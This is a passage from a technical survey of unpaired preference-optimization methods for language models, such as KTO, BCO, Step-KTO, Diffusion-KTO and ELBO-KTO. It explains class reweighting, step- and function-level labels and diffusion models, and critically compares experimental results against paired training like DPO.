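The correction requires the density ratio, which is how common a kind of prompt is among the good answers divided by how common it is among the bad ones. The classifier's odds equal this ratio only if the classes are the same size. With 200 bad answers, 40 on writing and 160 on coding, the odds would be 2 for writing and 0.125 for coding, although the density ratios are still 4 and 0.25. In a loss that adds up all examples, the raw odds would still give the bad writing and coding answers total weights of 80 and 20, correcting for both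 class size and topic. But BCO averages each class separately, so the raw odds would give the bad answers half the intended weight. Multiplying the odds by the number of bad answers divided by the number of good ones fixes this.

The correction also has a drawback. It makes the bad class resemble the good one, so 80 complaints about code count as only 20, even though this chatbot most needs to improve at coding. A developer could instead reweight the good answers, by 0.25 for writing and 4 for coding. The classes would match just as well and the emphasis would stay on code, but training would depend heavily on only 20 good coding answers. KTO could use either set of weights, since Ethayarajh and colleagues note that λ_D and λ_U could be set in more complex ways.

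DRO's learned baseline can have a similar effect without a separate classifier. Suppose V has learned the average label for each topic, 0.8 for writing and 0.2 for coding. At the start of training, each of the 80 good writing answers has its probability pushed up with a strength of 0.2, and each of the 20 bad ones has its probability pushed down with a strength of 0.8, so the upward and downward totals are both 16. Both totals are also 16 for coding. Complaints about code keep their full share of the training, and no example needs an unusually large weight.

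### When the weights explode

A bad answer gets a very large weight if answers to its type of prompt almost never get a thumbs-down. Suppose only one of the 100 bad answers is about writing and 99 are about coding, while the good answers are still 80% writing and 20% coding. The one bad writing answer then has a weight of 80, and each bad coding answer has a weight of about 0.2.

A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the total weight, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1.6, so the 100 bad answers count for less than two equally weighted ones. If the writing complaint was a misclick, 80 percent of the bad answers' weight comes from a mistaken label. If there were no writing complaints, no weighting could make the classes match.

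Weights can also become too small. A classifier that represents each prompt with many numbers but has few prompts to learn from can memorize which prompts had bad answers. It then predicts almost no chance of a thumbs-up for those prompts, so the bad answers get tiny weights and have almost no effect on training.

Hugging Face keeps the correction as an option for BCO in version 1.12.0 of TRL and recommends it when the good and bad prompts differ a lot. The classifier is trained on 1,024 prompts by default, and TRL keeps every weight between 0.5 and 10.

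These limits prevent extreme weights but weaken the correction even in ordinary cases. In the table above, the weight of 0.25 on coding complaints would rise to 0.5, so their total weight would be 40 instead of 20. If there were only one writing complaint, the upper limit would reduce its weight from 80 to 10. Writing would then make up about 17 percent of the bad answers' weight, compared with 80 percent of the good answers.

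The evidence for the correction is limited. The 2024 version of Jung and colleagues' paper reports that BCO worked well for two base models on three datasets that simulated a mismatch between good and bad prompts. The 2025 version leaves out the correction and these experiments, and uses HelpSteer2 instead.

HelpSteer2 is a weak test of this problem because its good and bad answers mostly share the same prompts. Jung and colleagues kept two answers per prompt, excluded ties and labeled an answer good only if it had the top score, so no prompt has two good answers. About 5,600 of the 7,221 prompts have one good and one bad answer, and the other 1,600 or so have two bad ones. BCO's success on HelpSteer2 without the correction doesn't show how well it would do if the good and bad labels were mostly on different topics.

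## Labels on reasoning steps, code functions and images

A label can cover one step of a solution or one function in a program instead of a whole text answer, which helps to show where the answer went wrong. It can also cover the output of a diffusion model, which builds an image or a text by gradually removing noise or filling in masked words. However, the implied reward r depends on the probability of the output, which is usually infeasible to compute for diffusion models.

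### Labelling each step of a solution

One mistake after many correct steps can make a final answer wrong, and faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels every step of a mathematical solution as well as its final answer. A program checks the final answer against the known one. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, is prompted to judge whether each step is correct, given the reference solution for comparison.

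Each step s has its own implied reward:

r(x, s) = log( π(s | x, earlier steps) / π_ref(s | x, earlier steps) )

These rewards add up to the r of the whole solution. Lin and colleagues put each one into a KTO loss with the step's label, average over steps, and add the result to the ordinary KTO loss for the final answer. The reference point z0 for a step is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next step. It is much smaller than the z0 for a whole solution. If the divergence for a ten-step solution is 10, the average for a step is about 1.

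In each of three training rounds, the current model wrote eight solutions to every problem. Problems with eight correct solutions were dropped, and the reference solution was added to problems with none. The table shows the percentage of problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model solved in a single try. The paired method, IRPO, combines DPO with an SFT loss.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
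|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.4 | 35.0 | 3.3 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 53.8 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| IRPO on pairs | 55.4 | 35.0 | 6.7 |
| KTO on final answers | 60.6 | 35.0 | 16.7 |
| Step-KTO | 63.2 | 47.5 | 16.7 |

Step labels probably help a little, but most of the improvement on MATH-500 came from labels on final answers, which account for 7.2 of the 9.8 points. With step labels added, the model solved 13 more of the 500 problems, and five more on AMC, which has only 40. Step-KTO also beat KTO on MATH-500 with two 70-billion-parameter models, but only by 0.6 and 1.0 points.

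The evidence for sounder reasoning is weaker. Lin and colleagues used another language model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to look for errors in solutions that reached the right answer. Before training, 27.3 percent of these solutions contained a faulty step. This fell to 21.1 percent with KTO (about 64 of 303 solutions) and 19.9 percent with Step-KTO (about 63 of 316). Rewarding correct final answers, as KTO does, accounted for most of the reduction.

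Lin and colleagues sampled the data so that they could train on pairs of final answers. Pairing individual steps is harder, because a fair pair needs two versions of a step that follow the same earlier steps, and separately written solutions soon diverge. Step-DPO, the paired method for steps, has to find the first error and then generate a correct continuation from that point. After one round, Step-DPO solved 56.8 percent of MATH-500, compared with 59.4 percent for Step-KTO, which could use the solutions as they were.

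*MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps one label for the whole reasoning trace but weights its parts differently. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B factual questions with reasoning on and off. They labelled a trace good if the model was right only with reasoning on, and bad if it was right only with reasoning off. Other language models sorted the segments of each trace into 15 types, such as retrieval, comparison and backtracking. In a good trace, a segment's log ratios get more weight if the transition from the previous segment's type to its own is more common in good traces than in the data overall. In a bad trace, they get more weight if the transition is more common in bad traces than in the data overall.

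The reference point is a moving average of the KL divergence over the dataset. Accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, was 37.3 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for plain KTO. The data are unpaired because each question had to fall into the same class in three separate samplings, so no question has both a good and a bad trace. Since the good and bad traces come from different questions, the policy can learn from the topic instead of the reasoning.

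### Testing each function in a program

Code has an advantage over mathematics here, because a developer can run part of a program to see whether it works. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* describes a way to do this, using programming problems that already have a correct solution and tests:

1. A strong code model rewrites the correct solution as several functions. The researchers keep the rewrite if it still passes the original tests.
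2. The same model writes tests for each function, and the researchers keep those that the correct function passes.
3. They empty the functions, leaving only names, descriptions and inputs, and the model in training fills them in eight times.
4. They insert each new function into the correct program, with all the other functions unchanged, and run that function's tests.

The last step prevents one faulty function from making another look wrong. About 83 percent of the testable functions ended up with at least one valid test. To check the tests, the researchers made small changes to correct functions, such as reversing a comparison, and the tests caught 92.6 percent of these changes.

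The loss is the KTO loss for the whole program plus

(1/n) · (sum of the KTO losses for the tested functions)

where n is the number of functions. Each function's r covers only its own tokens, and its z0 is the KL divergence over that function, given the functions before it. Functions without valid tests add nothing. If a program has fewer than two tested functions, only the whole-program loss applies.

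The two labels can disagree. In one task-scheduling problem, a function gave too small an answer for some inputs, but the program passed because the original tests didn't include those inputs. When the researchers removed such conflicts, the function labels added almost nothing to ordinary KTO.

Early in training, the loss formula can make a faulty function in a passing program more likely, although the paper describes the loss as penalizing that function. In a passing program with four functions, one of them faulty, the whole-program label pushes the faulty function's probability up with strength β/4 at the first step, while the function's own label pushes it down with strength β/16. The faulty function therefore becomes more likely, but by less than the correct ones. If the implied rewards of all four functions rise together and the reference points stay at zero, then at β = 0.1 the net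 push turns downward only when each function's reward reaches about 7. By then the whole program's implied reward r is about 28, and its loss has begun to saturate.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on BigCodeBench Hard, the most difficult part of a benchmark for practical programming.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.4 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
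| DPO | 5.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| KTO on whole programs | 6.1 | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| KTO with function labels | 6.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |

The paper reports relative improvements over KTO of up to 11.5 percent, but this benchmark has only 148 problems, so the function labels led to just one, two and one more solved problems in the three comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain held up across three training runs with different random seeds, with its average score rising from 11.3 to 12.8. Its average also rose from 10.9 to 12.3 on LiveCodeBench, another hard benchmark. On the other five benchmarks, the averages were nearly identical.

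There is better evidence that the labels correctly identify faulty functions. Replacing the functions labelled bad with correct versions fixed 74.9 percent of the failing programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions fixed 32.9 percent, and replacing functions labelled good fixed 1.2 percent.

The researchers also tried labels from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, which could read each function and its tests. It correctly labelled 94.1 percent of the failing functions but only 52.2 percent of the passing ones. Training on its labels lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on BigCodeBench Hard from 12.8 to 9.5, below the score with ordinary KTO. Step-KTO also relies on a language model's judgement, so similar mistakes may have limited what it gained from step labels.

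Most of this data could have been paired. DPO used the problems that had both a passing and a failing program, and KTO could also use problems with only passing or only failing programs. But every problem came with a correct solution, which a developer could pair with any failing program. A developer could even pair individual functions, since all eight attempts fill in the same outline. Those pairs would be imperfect because the code before the function usually differs, so the offset would not cancel exactly.

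### Images from a diffusion model

An image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Many different sequences of intermediate images can lead to the same final image, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, avoid this sum by applying KTO to one step at a time. Their method, Diffusion-KTO, replaces r with

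log( π(u_(t−1) | u_t, x) / π_ref(u_(t−1) | u_t, x) )

where x is the prompt and u_t is the image with t steps of noise left. This ratio is easy to compute, because each step follows a normal distribution centred on the model's prediction. Training takes a labelled image, adds a random amount of noise and calculates the ratio for a single step. Unlike in Step-KTO, the step has no label of its own and takes the label of the finished image.

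The reference point becomes the KL divergence for one denoising step, which Li and colleagues estimate from mismatched examples, as KTO does. They treat β times the log ratio as the full value of a step, leaving out the offset, which here depends on the noisy image as well as the prompt.

The log ratio for one denoising step is much smaller than for a whole text, so β has to be much larger. Li and colleagues used 5,000, at which the weight on an example's gradient falls by half when its log ratio is only 0.00035 from the reference point. Of the three value functions they compared, the sigmoid did best, as it had for text.

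They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of comparisons between images. An image counted as good if it had won at least one comparison, which produced about 238,000 good images and 691,000 bad ones. A stricter definition, which required an image to win every comparison, gave worse results. During training, 80 percent of the sampled images were good, so good images had four times the total weight of bad ones. For text, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend only 1 to 1.5 times.

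Human judges preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to the original model's 75 percent of the time, and to those of Diffusion-DPO, the paired equivalent, 69 percent of the time. The human study collected only 300 responses in total. Automatic judges were less consistent. Diffusion-KTO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on PickScore, a model trained to predict human preferences, for 61.8 percent of the Pick-a-Pic prompts but only 52.7 percent of the prompts in another set, PartiPrompts. On HPS v2, a second such model, the figures were 51.6 and 46.1 percent.

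Paired training was also possible here, since the labels came from splitting comparisons. Li and colleagues also simulated a user who likes any image above a certain aesthetic score and dislikes the rest, which requires no pairs. The model learned this preference, but they did not compare the result with paired training. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) describes a later method that needs only examples of good images.

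### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model can fill in the words of an answer in many orders, and the order can affect the probability. Suppose an answer has two words. If the model fills in the first word first, the answer has a probability of 0.4, and if it starts with the second word, 0.1. With a random order, the true probability is the average, 0.25. For a long answer there are far too many orders to check. (*DUEL* (2026) shows that the probability is exact if a fixed rule determines which word comes next, because only one order then remains.)

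*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* replaces the log probability with its evidence lower bound (ELBO). The method, ELBO-KTO, estimates this bound by hiding l of the answer's L tokens at random, adding up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens, and multiplying by L/l. The average over all ways of hiding tokens is the ELBO. It equals the average log probability over all orders, which in the example is log 0.2, slightly below the true log 0.25. ELBO-KTO then replaces r with the policy's ELBO minus the reference model's.

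A lower bound works for good answers because raising it raises the minimum possible value of the true probability. For bad answers, however, lowering the bound does not guarantee that the true probability falls. If training changed the two probabilities in the example from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.02, the ELBO would fall from log 0.2 to log 0.1, but the true probability would rise from 0.25 to 0.26. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, raise this objection to reinforcement learning with the ELBO. For bad answers, they instead reduce a mixture of the lower bound and an upper bound. Their method beat earlier reinforcement learning methods for these models by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 27.0 on Sudoku, although they also changed how they hide tokens. *GDSD* (2026) warns that bias from the ELBO can make reinforcement learning collapse. ELBO-KTO uses the lower bound for both labels,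 so it is exposed to the same problem.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLaDA 1.5* that the gap between the ELBO and the true log probability can be small in a well-trained model, and that the symmetry of the DPO loss further reduces the error. This second effect is weaker with single labels, because there is no paired answer whose error could offset the error in the labelled one.

Estimating the ELBO from a few random maskings adds noise, and the sigmoid turns some of this noise into bias. Suppose β = 0.1 and a good answer's implied reward is 20 above the reference point, so its loss should be 0.119. If the estimate is equally likely to be 0 or 40, the average loss is 0.259, even though the average estimate is correct. The researchers prove that, with weights of 1, this bias in the loss is at most

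(β/4) · √Ψ

where Ψ is the average variance of the estimates after subtracting the reference point. The variance of the loss is at most the square of β/4 times Ψ. These bounds cover only the noise from random masking, not the gap between the ELBO and the true log probability.

Using more maskings reduces the noise, and so does using the same maskings for both models. In slides from April 2026 for *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, the win rate over the original model rose from 57.0 percent with two maskings per answer to 62.5 percent with four and 65.9 percent with eight. With eight maskings, using different maskings for the two models lowered the win rate to 61.1 percent.

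ELBO-KTO's reference point is the average estimated reward in the batch. It needs no mismatched pairs and can be negative, which makes it closer to BCO's δ than to KTO's z0. When a batch has equal numbers of good and bad answers, β times this average is the midpoint between the two classes. Removing the reference point lowered the win rate by 5 to 9 points, depending on the settings. The researchers did not test it against KTO's own estimate.

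The final models beat the original LLaDA-8B-Instruct 65.9 percent of the time after training on kto-mix-14k, a dataset of about 13,500 labelled answers, and 62.3 percent of the time after training on UltraFeedback. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and a second OpenAI model gave similar results. The judge preferred the good answers in kto-mix-14k to the original model's answers 70.1 percent of the time, and those in UltraFeedback 61.6 percent of the time, so the model trained on UltraFeedback did about as well as the good answers it learned from. That model's GSM8K score rose from 79.5 to 82.8.

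Both datasets could have supported paired training, since UltraFeedback consists of pairs and kto-mix-14k is the single-label counterpart of a paired dataset. Zhu and colleagues' LLaDA 1.5 uses a paired version of the same idea, DPO with ELBOs, and had win rates of 57.2 and 60.3 percent against the same original model. But it trained on 350,000 pairs from other sources, while ELBO-KTO trained on data much like the test prompts, so the comparison doesn't show whether single labels or pairs work better for these models. ELBO-KTO needs less memory because it can process one answer at a time.

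## Experiments that compare unpaired with paired training

Experiments usually compare KTO with DPO by training both on the same preference pairs, with each pair split into one good and one bad answer for KTO. Both methods then train on the same text, but KTO's labels come from comparisons between two answers rather than from judgments of single answers. Other experiments drop one answer from each pair, start from ratings, or start from good-or-bad labels and build the pairs afterwards.

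### The same pairs, split into single labels

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on the seven Pythia and Llama models from their earlier experiment, which range from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 again judged the answers against the SFT targets. When SFT came first, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the choice of method matters. Capacity can't mean size alone, since the difference was significant for the Llama model with 7 billion parameters but not for the Pythia model with 12 billion.

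KTO without SFT also did about as well as SFT followed by KTO on the two larger Llama models. No other method in the experiment did as well without SFT as with it. DPO without SFT made the answers much longer, with rambling and whole invented conversations, while KTO kept the average length roughly the same.

Later runs on Llama 3 8B, at the learning rate recommended for KTO, also suggest that SFT is optional. With SFT first, the model scored 10.6 on AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length), 65.2 on BBH and 60.2 on GSM8K. Without it, the scores were 11.3, 65.3 and 57.9.

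Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT for one pass over UltraFeedback. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Benchmark | SFT only | DPO | KTO | KTO, one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| BBH | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| TydiQA | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
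| AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| Average | 35.9 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 39.7 |

KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K is probably not due to chance. Even if the test had only 200 problems, as seems likely from the scores, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors. But GSM8K accounts for more than half of KTO's lead in the average score, and DPO was 5.3 points better on TydiQA. DPO's average was only 0.2 points above SFT's, so DPO may have been a weak baseline in this setup.

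### One answer per prompt

The last column of the table shows the results of training with KTO on only one answer from each pair, which halved the data. The average barely changed, and KTO still beat DPO on every benchmark except MMLU, where it was 0.2 points behind.

The OpenAssistant experiment with Mistral 7B, mentioned earlier, also included KTO on all the answers. The table gives the win rates against the SFT targets, with 90 percent confidence intervals.

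| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, no preference training | 52.5% ± 3.7 |
| DPO on the pairs | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| KTO on all answers | 65.2% ± 3.6 |
| KTO on one answer per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 |
| Official instruction-tuned Mistral 7B | 62.1% ± 3.1 |

With one answer per prompt, KTO scores 3.1 points higher than DPO, but the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this setup resembles naturally unpaired data because no OpenAssistant answer depended on the other answers to the same prompt. This is true of the answers' text, but their labels still came from comparisons.

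Workers at an annotation company also judged the OpenAssistant models. They saw a conversation with two possible replies, one from the model and one from the dataset, and picked the more appropriate one. They skipped questions that required specialist knowledge, such as coding, which left 214 comparisons for each method. KTO won 72.9 percent of its comparisons and DPO won 62.1 percent, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4 judged the same two models, their win rates were 65.2 and 60.0 percent, which did not differ significantly.

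The 65.2 percent matches the result for KTO trained on all answers, so the human evaluation supports KTO on split pairs but does not test it on one answer per prompt. GPT-4 agreed with the individual human judgements only about two thirds of the time, so there is reason for caution about the small win-rate differences that most of these studies report.

### BCO, KTO and DPO on three datasets

Jung and colleagues' results were less favourable to KTO. They trained four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B) on UltraFeedback and on Capybara, a dataset of synthetic multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the chosen answers in the test set, and each win rate was an average over three training runs.

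KTO and the cross-entropy loss without the reward shift both beat SFT but generally fell short of DPO. BCO performed about as well as DPO in most cases. It did better than DPO on the two larger models with UltraFeedback, but those differences were not statistically significant.

These win rates are not corrected for length. After training on Capybara, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 417 tokens per answer with BCO, 387 with DPO and 323 with KTO. Jung and colleagues observe that win rates rose roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. They instructed GPT-4o to ignore length, but it may not have done so, and some of KTO's deficit may therefore come from its shorter answers.

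Their third dataset, HelpSteer2, contains ratings, which they turned into labels for BCO and KTO and into pairs for DPO. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two small models.

This test differs from splitting pairs because the labels contain information that the pairs lack. Two answers with helpfulness scores of 1 and 3, on a scale that goes up to 4, both get a bad label, but DPO still learns to favour the second. But leaving out ties put the single-answer methods, BCO and KTO, at a disadvantage, because they could have used those prompts, unlike DPO.

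They also used HelpSteer2 to train two models that had already been through preference training, and scored them on three chat benchmarks. Arena-Hard measures the win rate against an early version of GPT-4 on difficult prompts. The last column is the average answer length on that benchmark. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) is a paired method that pushes the gap between the two implied rewards towards a fixed target. NCA is the method that estimates the prompt offset from several answers.

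| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.28 | 20.90 | 26.86 | 830 |
| + DPO | 8.17 | 25.99 | 29.50 | 746 |
| + IPO | 8.19 | 30.31 | 20.39 | 432 |
| + KTO | 8.24 | 23.42 | 27.81 | 707 |
| + NCA | 8.32 | 25.63 | 29.64 | 728 |
| + BCO | 8.32 | 28.61 | 31.37 | 762 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.43 | 31.43 | 47.73 | 776 |
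| + DPO | 8.40 | 30.95 | 47.82 | 772 |
| + IPO | 8.48 | 32.97 | 50.18 | 636 |
| + KTO | 8.30 | 28.25 | 47.76 | 775 |
| + NCA | 8.45 | 30.24 | 48.98 | 791 |
| + BCO | 8.59 | 30.54 | 50.60 | 754 |

BCO has the highest Arena-Hard score for both models, and the highest or joint-highest score on MT-bench. On AlpacaEval 2, IPO scores higher than BCO for both models. BCO's AlpacaEval 2 score on Qwen2.5 is also slightly below DPO's and below that of the model before this training. Many of the gaps are small. On Arena-Hard, BCO leads DPO by 1.9 points on Llama and 2.8 on Qwen2.5, and the scores have a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

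### When the labels come first

Most benchmarks described as unpaired are preference datasets whose pairs have been split into separate answers. Jung and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of real-world benchmarks with good-or-bad labels. Two studies from 2026 come closer to natural labels by starting with answers marked good or bad, then pairing them for DPO.

In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web over many steps. The record of a whole search counted as good if it was complete and its evidence supported the answer, and as bad if, for example, the answer was wrong or the agent ran out of time or misused its tools. KTO trained on 10,672 of these records, half of them good. DPO trained on 7,080 pairs from the same pool, with the same learning rate and β. The scores are percentages of correct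 answers on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online.

| Training | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 53.5 | 65.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.5 | 63.5 |
| SFT, then KTO | 57.0 | 66.5 |

KTO answered 15 more questions than DPO at the smaller size and 6 more at the larger. Chen and colleagues caution that these figures do not establish statistical significance, and that the experiment compares two training recipes without isolating the effect of the loss, because the data took different forms. KTO's lead did not come from training on more text per pass, since DPO's 7,080 pairs contain 14,160 answers, counting repeats.

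However, KTO also reduced the share of searches that the smaller model completed from 87.5 to 79.0 percent, and raised the share that ran out of time from 9.5 to 20.0 percent. Accuracy still rose, but the bad labels were meant to discourage running out of time, among other faults.

The study of training on code, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, also started from labels. Each DPO pair matched a program that passed its tests with one that failed. In one set of results, KTO was higher than DPO on five of seven benchmark scores and lower on two, and the largest difference was 1.2 points.

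### Testing on a different kind of data

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the methods on split pairs but also tested the models on material they had not been trained on. For the summarization task, for example, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles as well. They used GPT-5 nano to compare its summaries with ones written by people.

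| Training on Reddit data | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no SFT | 85.2% | 38.3% |
| KTO, no SFT | 79.0% | 41.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |

DPO did better than KTO on Reddit posts both with and without SFT, and on news with SFT. Without SFT, KTO's score fell by 2 points on Reddit posts and 10 on news, while DPO's fell by 5 and 20. KTO therefore depended less on SFT, as Ethayarajh and colleagues had found, but still scored higher with it.

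The difference between KTO and DPO depended on the task. In question answering, the models were trained on data from an engineering forum and tested on data from a cooking forum, and the two methods scored within 3 points of each other on Llama after SFT. In the safety task, the models were trained on prompts about cybercrime and tested on prompts about violence. On OLMo 3 7B without SFT, 76.5 percent of KTO's answers to the new prompts were safe, compared with 58.1 percent of DPO's. This advantage may be fragile, because KTO's score on Llama was 70.5 percent without SFT and 35.5 percent with it.

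Karouzos and colleagues also compared their automatic judge with human annotators on question answering. The judge agreed with individual annotators 62 to 80 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 69 to 77 percent of the time. Some of GPT-4's disagreement with people in the KTO evaluation may therefore reflect disagreement among people.

### Why the results disagree

The learning rate is an obvious possible cause, because KTO is very sensitive to it. KTO's designers recommend 5e-6. Jung and colleagues trained KTO at a tenth of that rate (5e-7) on UltraFeedback and Capybara, and at a twenty-fifth (2e-7) for the HelpSteer2 win rates.

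| Experiment | DPO's rate | KTO's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues, most experiments | 5e-7 | 5e-7 | KTO equal or better |
| Jung and colleagues, UltraFeedback and Capybara | 5e-7 | 5e-7 | DPO generally better |
| Jung and colleagues, HelpSteer2 win rates | 2e-7 | 2e-7 | KTO better on small models only |
| Chen and colleagues, search agents | 5e-7 | 5e-7 | KTO better |
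| Karouzos and colleagues | 1e-5 | 8e-7 | Depends on the task |
| Liu and colleagues, offline runs for *Humanline* | 5e-6 | 5e-6 | About equal |

Using the same learning rate for both methods probably hurt KTO's results, but that can't by itself explain why the studies disagree. Among the studies that used 5e-7 for both, KTO did better in some and worse in others.

KTO's designers advise giving KTO a higher learning rate than DPO, but Karouzos and colleagues gave DPO a rate more than 12 times KTO's. After SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news data, Llama won 61.6 percent of its comparisons on Reddit posts. DPO raised this to 87.7 percent, while KTO left it almost unchanged at 60.9 percent, which looks like undertraining. But at the same learning rate, KTO raised the model that had SFT on Reddit data alone from 59.6 to 81.1 percent.

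Jung and colleagues offer another explanation for KTO's weaker results, which is that its reference point fell to zero early in training on Capybara. During that training, KTO and the unshifted cross-entropy stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO and BCO did. BCO's results give this explanation some support, because BCO and the unshifted cross-entropy used the same learning rate and differed only in the shift δ. A higher learning rate might still have closed the gap, but they did not try one. Another reason not to treat the HelpSteer2 result as a fair test of KTO is that the loss weights they report for it appear to favour the wrong class.

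SFT may explain more of the disagreement. In their main experiments, Jung and colleagues first ran SFT on the chosen answers from the same dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues found no clear difference between KTO and DPO on the seven models trained this way either. KTO's lead was largest when models had no SFT or, like Zephyr, had SFT on other data. The models also differ by several generations, and the judges (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 nano) compared the answers with different reference texts.

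Other recent papers have the same learning-rate problem. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses 5e-7 for both methods, and *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) uses 5e-8 for both, a hundredth of the recommended starting rate for KTO. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a search range for each method's settings, but lists only β and the two class weights for KTO's objective. A search over only those three would omit the learning rate.

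### Tuning both kinds of loss on the same pairs

A comparison is fairer when every method is tuned separately, as Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) did in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tested eight losses, four that compare the two answers in a pair and four that score each answer separately. For each loss they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to follow general instructions, and the smaller model also to summarize Reddit posts. They repeated the instruction experiment with Mistral 7B and tested the methods on mathematics with two Qwen2.5 models.

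After tuning, no method clearly beat DPO. Losses that compared the answers did better than losses that scored them separately, and this distinction mattered more than any other feature of the loss. The difference appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

The eight losses do not include KTO or BCO, but one of them, APO-Zero, is very close to KTO. Its loss for a pair is

−σ( β · r(x, y_w) ) + σ( β · r(x, y_l) )

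Adding 1 to APO-Zero's loss for a pair of answers gives the sum of KTO's losses for the same two answers, with both weights at 1 and z0 fixed at zero. A constant doesn't affect training, so APO-Zero is KTO without its estimate of the reference point. Another of the losses, a version of ASFT, is BCO's cross-entropy without the shift and with the log odds of the answer under the policy in place of r.

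This is better evidence for pairs than a comparison at one shared setting, but it may still understate what KTO can do. Gorbatovski and colleagues only tried learning rates up to 1e-6 in this search, a fifth of KTO's recommended rate. For general instructions, SFT also used different data from the preference training, so leaving out the estimate of z0 may have mattered a little. None of the eight losses includes BCO's shift, which made a clear difference in Jung and colleagues' experiments. A search that covers the full versions of KTO and BCO, with learning rates up to at least 5e-6, would be much more conclusive.

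### Using fewer comparisons

Karouzos and colleagues also varied the amount of data. The good answers were new summaries of the news articles written by Llama 3.3 70B, and the bad answers were the original summaries. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on only 10 percent of these pairs, its win rate on news fell from 78.5 to 77.1 percent with DPO and rose from 83.0 to 84.4 percent with KTO. SFT on the new summaries alone did about as well as KTO, with 83.4 percent on the full data and 83.7 percent on the smaller set. The improvement therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger model, with the bad labels adding little.

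Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, combine a few comparisons with many unlabelled single answers. They say each comparison costs $10 to $30 and takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, while many fields already have large collections of questions and answers made for SFT.

SSPO scores an answer by its average log probability per token, multiplied by β. It uses the comparisons to choose the score threshold that would misclassify the fewest preferred and rejected answers, then labels each unpaired answer good if it scores above the threshold and bad if below. The threshold serves a similar purpose to BCO's δ, but it depends on the whole distribution of preferred and rejected scores instead of the two averages. Training begins with the comparisons alone, and the unpaired answers get more weight as the scores become more reliable.

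With Mistral 7B Instruct, SSPO trained on 1 percent of UltraFeedback's comparisons consistently beat strong baselines trained on 10 percent. SSPO also learned from additional unpaired answers, which a method such as DPO can't use. Lee and colleagues show that unpaired text can replace many comparisons, but the model labelled that text itself, so the result does not measure the value of a person's thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

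## What a comparison tells that a label does not

Someone who compares two answers picks the better one, even if both are good or both are bad, so the comparison doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. A good-or-bad label does show this, but not how good the answer is or what standard the rater applied.

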